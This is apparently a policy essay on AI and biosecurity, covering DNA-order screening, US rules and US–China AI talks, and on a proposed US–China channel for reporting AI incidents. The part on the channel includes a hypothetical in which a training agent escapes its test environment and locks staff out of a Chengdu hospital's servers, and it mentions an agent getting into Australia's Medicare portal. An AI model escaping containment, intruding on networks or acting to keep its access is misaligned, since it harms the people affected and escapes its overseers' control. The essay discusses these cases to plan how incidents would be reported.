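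Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the treaty's members to spend less time analysing the details of the proposal and more on using the political opening. This was sensible advice because the proposal had hardly any details. But a system that "everyone can trust" would be difficult to achieve, because governments would have to agree on who builds it, what data it uses and who decides when it is wrong. Russia would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model it could not examine. Yet any government allowed to examine the model might learn how to evade detection.

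The treaty's members already had a group working on verification. They created it in December 2022 to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, including on compliance, transparency and new science, according to a US government statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. The group works by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree even on creating two fairly modest bodies, one to review new science and one to help members with training and equipment.

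The group does not appear to have settled verification by late 2026. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute on 25 November, Khotcholava (2026) was still arguing that any new measures must cover threats to agriculture and equipment as well as those that AI makes possible. The next review conference is due by 2027.

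### Checking orders for DNA

Screening orders for custom-made DNA is a narrower measure that does not require inspecting weapons laboratories. Biologists often buy this DNA from companies that build it chemically. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* outlines a process in which the company compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, considers whether the customer seems suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order.

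A university hospital that orders part of a flu virus for vaccine research would probably get it after a few questions, but an unknown customer with no laboratory address should not. This screening works whether the design came from a textbook or a chatbot, which is why AI companies like it. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. A rule on DNA companies also costs AI companies nothing, which may have made the letter easier to sign.

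Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private groups wrote screening software over the next few years, and many companies adopted it. But a company that screens must pay people to follow up suspicious orders, and it may lose impatient customers to a competitor that doesn't.

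The checks are also less effective when an order doesn't resemble anything already on a list. The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* warns that they become less reliable if AI can change a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. Screening software therefore has to improve along with the design tools, and someone has to test it.

### The American rules of November 2026

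The US government set screening conditions for federally funded research in 2024. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

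- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who their customers are, and keep records for at least eight years.
- Suppliers and screening services must report suspicious orders to the authorities.
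- New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised.

A researcher who commits a violation can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, which is an improvement on asking companies to vouch for themselves.

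*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the journal *Science*, gives three American specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder and hoped companies would extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen and that the policy does not cover machines already in use. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

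The policy's largest gap is that it binds only people who take federal research money. A privately funded company or an individual can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. NTI observes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy without Congress.

Congress could close the domestic gap. In February two senators introduced a bill to require screening of both customers and orders, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026), and the House has its own bill. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills into one law covering every supplier in the American market. Several large DNA companies support such a law, presumably because it would also bind their less careful competitors.

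### Suppliers in other countries

Even a complete American law would not cover foreign suppliers' sales to other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, though this is a share of companies, not of DNA sold. DNA is light and easy to mail, so a customer refused by American companies can try a supplier in a country without such rules.

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). As a rough illustration, suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each of those stops 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random would then fail 72% of the time, and the police might investigate. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't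 screen would face no check. This is why Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep it unclear which companies might let an order through.

Trade could extend screening without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American market-access requirements could lead foreign companies to adopt screening. A Chinese supplier that wants to sell to American universities might find it simpler to screen everyone. Small companies that sell only at home would have no such incentive, and they matter most in a weakest-link problem.

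### James Lewis and the joint statement

Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis in August 2026, describes calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". He thinks an agreement needs a small number of participants who share a sense of danger and a wish to do something about it. He believes China and Russia are unwilling to talk seriously, and he warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down.

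In November 2025, American and Chinese specialists met in Beijing for an unofficial dialogue. It led to a joint statement by NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), a Chinese organisation with close ties to the government. In it, the two organisations make seven requests of the international community, including cooperation against misuse by non-state actors, joint assessment of the risks from AI in biology, and mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers under each country's own laws. They also agree that nobody should ever create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

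None of the seven points would require a government to open its laboratories to inspectors or to admit a weapons programme. That probably made agreement easier. It also means Lewis and the two organisations are partly discussing different things, since he is thinking of a formal agreement between the major powers.

They do disagree about some facts. Lewis writes that biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use" and that AI doesn't change this. If that were right, screening DNA orders would target the wrong step. But only nine of the 153 novices in the Boston trial completed its core sequence, which suggests that making a virus is hard for beginners and worth keeping hard.

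Lewis also claims that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. A cult did contaminate salad bars in Oregon with salmonella in 1984, making 751 people ill, but the attack on the Tokyo subway used sarin, a chemical weapon. Lewis also leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001 and Japan's germ warfare in China during the Second World War. Attacks have been rare, perhaps partly because states fear infecting their own people, but that fear would not restrain an apocalyptic cult.

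His judgement of China was also partly a factual claim, and events have weakened it. In September 2026, less than a month after his article appeared, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. His broader doubt may still prove correct, because accepting limits is a much bigger step than agreeing to talk.

The rest of the disagreement is political. Lewis wants the leaders of the nuclear powers to negotiate and fears that private organisations would turn the talks into "seminars". NTI and CACDA, which are private organisations, think experts can prepare standards that governments later adopt. The Soviet case largely supports Lewis on state weapons, because no group of experts could have made Moscow give up Biopreparat. Screening, however, would not limit what American or Chinese laboratories may do, and most of the cost falls on DNA companies, so China could hardly use it to hold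 back American AI.

Lewis would rather supplement existing agreements than write a new one, and the Biological Weapons Convention is a place to start. It already obliges members to prevent people on their territory from making biological weapons. At the next review conference, members could declare that this duty includes screening DNA orders. Poorer members would need help with the screening. The conference also works by consensus, so a single government could block the declaration.

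## The US–China incident channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China promised to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Promising to warn a rival about accidents is less demanding than accepting a weapons ban, because neither government has to open a laboratory or destroy a stockpile. By mid-November the channel was not yet in operation, and neither government had said publicly what each side would have to report.

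### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. Each side published its own summary, and they never held a second round. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

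Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more hopeful, saying the visit had brought AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. Both descriptions seem fair, since the two leaders did reach an agreement on AI, but only four months later.

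The two governments agreed on the incident channel through trade negotiators. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng set up an AI dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. They held its first session during the same talks. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced both the dialogue and the incident channel when it ended.

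Speaking in New York on 10 November about what he expected from the next summit, Bessent said he wanted the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and to have a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later the alert system was still not operational, and the governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

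Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. The summary does not mention the incident channel.

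### The two texts

The White House published its account of the September agreement late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
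| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts match closely. By contrast, no written statement from the talks includes the November understanding on military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The difference in names is mostly a matter of taste. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House wrote that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt it. The names could matter if the two sides disagreed about what the channel covers. An ordinary AI agent that hacked a ministry would not count as superintelligence as researchers use the term, though the White House clearly does not mean it so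 narrowly.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent's speech added subjects for discussion, such as testing models before release, but China's public summary did not list them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

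The two governments have therefore held the dialogue at least once, in September. Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and China's commerce ministry expected another session before the end of November. Neither government appears to have announced one by 24 November, although the leaders' conversation about AI may have replaced it.

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. He was under some pressure at home to show progress because a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The announcement suggests that Trump wants an agreement, or wants to appear to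 want one, but the Chinese summary from the day before contains nothing like it. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written text from that meeting would be much better evidence of progress than another announcement.

### How an alert would travel

For an alert to be useful, information has to pass through at least five stages. The first two take place inside one country.

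| Stage | What has to happen | Public rule by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A developer notices what its system has done | No joint rule |
| Report | The developer tells its own government | Partial rules in each country |
| Threshold | Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough | None |
| Alert | An office in one country informs an office in the other | An agreement to set up a channel, but no named offices |
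| Response | Someone stops the harm, shares records or calms the dispute | None |

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each country would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Existing laws only partly do this. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report certain incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports go to a state office that has no part in the channel with China. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require organisations to report serious security incidents on their own networks. These rules seem designed for the victims of an intrusion, not for a company whose AI agent has entered someone else's network.

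The threshold for an alert is harder to settle. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the Australian case, Triolo's trigger would have required an alert about the Medicare statistics portal, but Chan's would not have.

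A low threshold could bury an urgent message under hundreds of trivial ones, since OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about incidents by October. A high threshold would leave out intrusions that do no damage but look like spying.

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations address a similar problem for disease. A country that detects an unusual outbreak considers four questions: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. For an AI incident, officials might consider whether the harm is serious, whether the developer can explain what happened, whether other countries are exposed, and whether the victim could mistake the event for an attack. These questions would give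 officials common criteria, though they would still argue about the answers.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both countries' leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons or similarly critical systems. This suggests having technical staff exchange routine reports and keeping an urgent line for the few events that might start a crisis. Triolo thinks technical staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

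Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks "who sits at each end" of the channel. If Bessent and He Lifeng keep that role themselves, they would have the authority to act on an alert but not the knowledge to judge it, and they would be hard to reach at night.

### A hospital network goes down

In an invented example, a company in California is training an agent overnight. The agent gets out of its test environment and into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, which has 60 servers. To keep its access, the agent changes the servers' passwords, locking the staff out of three more servers every hour.

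The company notices after six hours and shuts the agent down. By then, the staff have lost 18 servers. The company tells the US government, which alerts China three hours later. The alert saves no servers because the agent has already stopped.

The alert can still make the repair much easier. The company's records show which machines the agent changed, so the hospital's technicians can concentrate on 18 servers rather than treating all 60 as suspect. If each takes two hours to examine, that saves 84 hours of work. Meanwhile, doctors are working on paper and ambulances may be taking patients elsewhere. The alert cannot change that or undo harm to a patient whose treatment came too late.

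The alert would probably matter most to the Chinese security services, which might otherwise mistake the accident for an attack. LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the channel for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case.

China would be more likely to believe the alert if it arrived early. A government running a secret operation has no reason to reveal it before the victim notices, so a confession made before then is fairly good evidence of an accident, and much better evidence than one made after an accusation. If the company took as long to recognise the incident as OpenAI took with the Medicare breach, the alert would arrive nearly eight weeks late. By then the hospital would have repaired its network and Beijing would have drawn its own conclusions.

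The channel would be more useful if governments could also use it to ask questions. Suppose the hospital notices the problem after one hour. Chinese officials ask Washington whether an American company is running the agent, Washington asks the companies, and the one running it finds and stops it three hours later. The hospital loses 12 servers instead of 18. Hugging Face also noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, so victims may often be the first to notice. The September texts do not specify whether a government can use the channel to ask a question, or how quickly the other must answer.

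An alert would help little if criminals in a third country were running the agent on a downloaded model. Washington and Beijing could each deny that the agent was theirs, but neither could easily check the other's denial, and neither could turn the agent off.

### What states promised after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union told other countries nothing for more than two days. On the morning of 28 April, radioactive particles on workers' shoes set off alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 km away. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening.

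Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It came into force a month later. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined within a few years.

The convention applies when radioactive material escapes, or probably will, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The country responsible must then:

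- notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and notify the IAEA itself;
- give the time, place and nature of the accident;
- provide any further information that could help to limit the harm;
- answer an affected country's requests for more information.

Each member also names an office that other members can reach at any hour. The duty to report covers accidents at reactors, fuel plants and waste stores. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, though the five countries that officially had them at the time declared they would report those accidents too. The convention has no inspectors and no penalties.

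By comparison, the US–China agreement includes only the general idea of an alert. It does not list what to report, define a serious event or name any offices.

Countries have followed the convention unevenly. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan sent the IAEA regular reports, but South Korea complained that Japan had released contaminated water into the sea without telling it first.

A worse case began in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. The IAEA asked governments in the region whether they had had an accident, and none admitted to one. In 2019 Olivier Masson and dozens of colleagues traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia has always denied that Mayak was the source. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so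 Russia could also have argued that they were too small to require an alert. If countries can decide for themselves whether an incident meets the reporting threshold, one that does not want to report can say that it falls below it.

Still, the convention has an advantage that an AI agreement would lack, because radioactive particles set off instruments abroad. A government that hides a large accident will probably be found out, as the Soviet Union was within three days. Australia, by contrast, did not notice OpenAI's agent in its Medicare portal. With AI, a government may learn of an incident abroad only if the developer finds it and decides to tell someone. Domestic laws that require companies to look for and report such incidents may therefore help the channel more than anything the two governments write about it.

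A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union resembles the AI channel more closely. The two countries promised to inform each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. They could send these messages over the hotline that had linked Washington and Moscow since 1963. Each side could see the value of knowing that a particular explosion was an accident, even if it didn't trust the other's intentions in general.

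### How much the rivalry allows

Trump met Xi on 19 November and told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen the same day that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran (2026) reports. The next day he announced the joint guardrails. The two statements can be reconciled, because an arrangement between two governments is not a global rule, and an alert system does not regulate what companies build. But they suggest that Trump would resist turning the channel into an international treaty.

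China may not want to slow development either, but there is little direct evidence of this. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. This is Trump's account of China's view, while Xi himself spoke about keeping AI under human control, which is compatible with developing it quickly. In any case, a notification system does not require either country to slow down.

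Export controls on computer chips are a more immediate problem. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US government announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The United States and nine partners had just signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including against smuggling of sensitive technology. China objected to what it called closed and exclusive groupings.

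A country can refuse to sell chips to a rival and still warn it about a runaway AI agent. But Bessent and He Lifeng lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, so a quarrel over chips could easily interrupt the work on alerts. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Moving the channel to a permanent technical office would partly protect it from trade disputes.

Politics has easily interrupted such contacts between the two armed forces before. In August 2022 China cancelled several military meetings, including one in a series on preventing accidents at sea and in the air, because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The maritime talks later resumed, and Global Times' *China, US hold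 military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the latest meeting took place in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. These channels are useful, but China closed one when tension was high, which is when an AI accident would be most dangerous.

Secrecy is another obstacle. A good incident report explains what the agent could do and how it escaped, and the most revealing incidents may involve models that a company has not announced. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An alert could leave out most of the technical detail, since a hospital, for example, needs to know which machines an agent changed but not how the agent was trained.

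Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on the US National Security Council, said that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He thinks both sides are reluctant to accept limits because China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. The November announcements would go further than the September agreement if they became written commitments. So far they have not, and there is little reason to think McGuire was wrong.

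His view is less discouraging for the channel than for a wider agreement, because he also thought that dialogue could build confidence and help each government understand the risks, and an alert system needs little more than that. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the most realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. This would be a reasonable topic for a first meeting, but a channel also needs rules before the first emergency. In The Straits Times, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University judges the summits by whether they create working arrangements that don't need the two presidents to step in each time.

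### Countries without a line

Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between the two countries covers most of the places where an accident with a frontier model would begin, but far fewer of those where it could do harm. If an American AI agent disabled a hospital in Nairobi, the September texts would not oblige anyone to call Kenya. Even Australia, an American ally, learned of the Medicare breach only through an inbox for security tips.

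The channel would also do nothing about a misunderstanding between India and Pakistan. The United States and China could help other countries by promising to alert any that their companies' systems had harmed. This would cause them some embarrassment, but neither would reveal much to the other.

The United Nations offers the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

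The panel's job is to summarise the evidence each year without recommending particular policies, and the dialogue ends in a non-binding summary by its chairs. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither has the power to receive confidential alerts or order a company to stop an agent. They could still help by developing a common definition of an AI incident, and smaller countries would have more say in it than if the United States and China wrote it alone. China favours such wide forums. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

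The national AI institutes have more technical skill but a narrower membership. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, formed a network of these institutes in 2024. The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya belong to it, but China does not. The members have jointly tested models, including agents in several languages, and have agreed on some testing methods. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network cannot require developers to report incidents.

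Britain's AISI and the American CAISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 this year. They could do this because its developer had published the weights. To assess an accident inside a company, they would need the company's records. If the US and China carry out Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods, CAISI and a Chinese counterpart would be well suited to house the staff who answer the alerts. These staff would know how to interpret an agent's records, and they could practise with simulated incidents before handling a real one.
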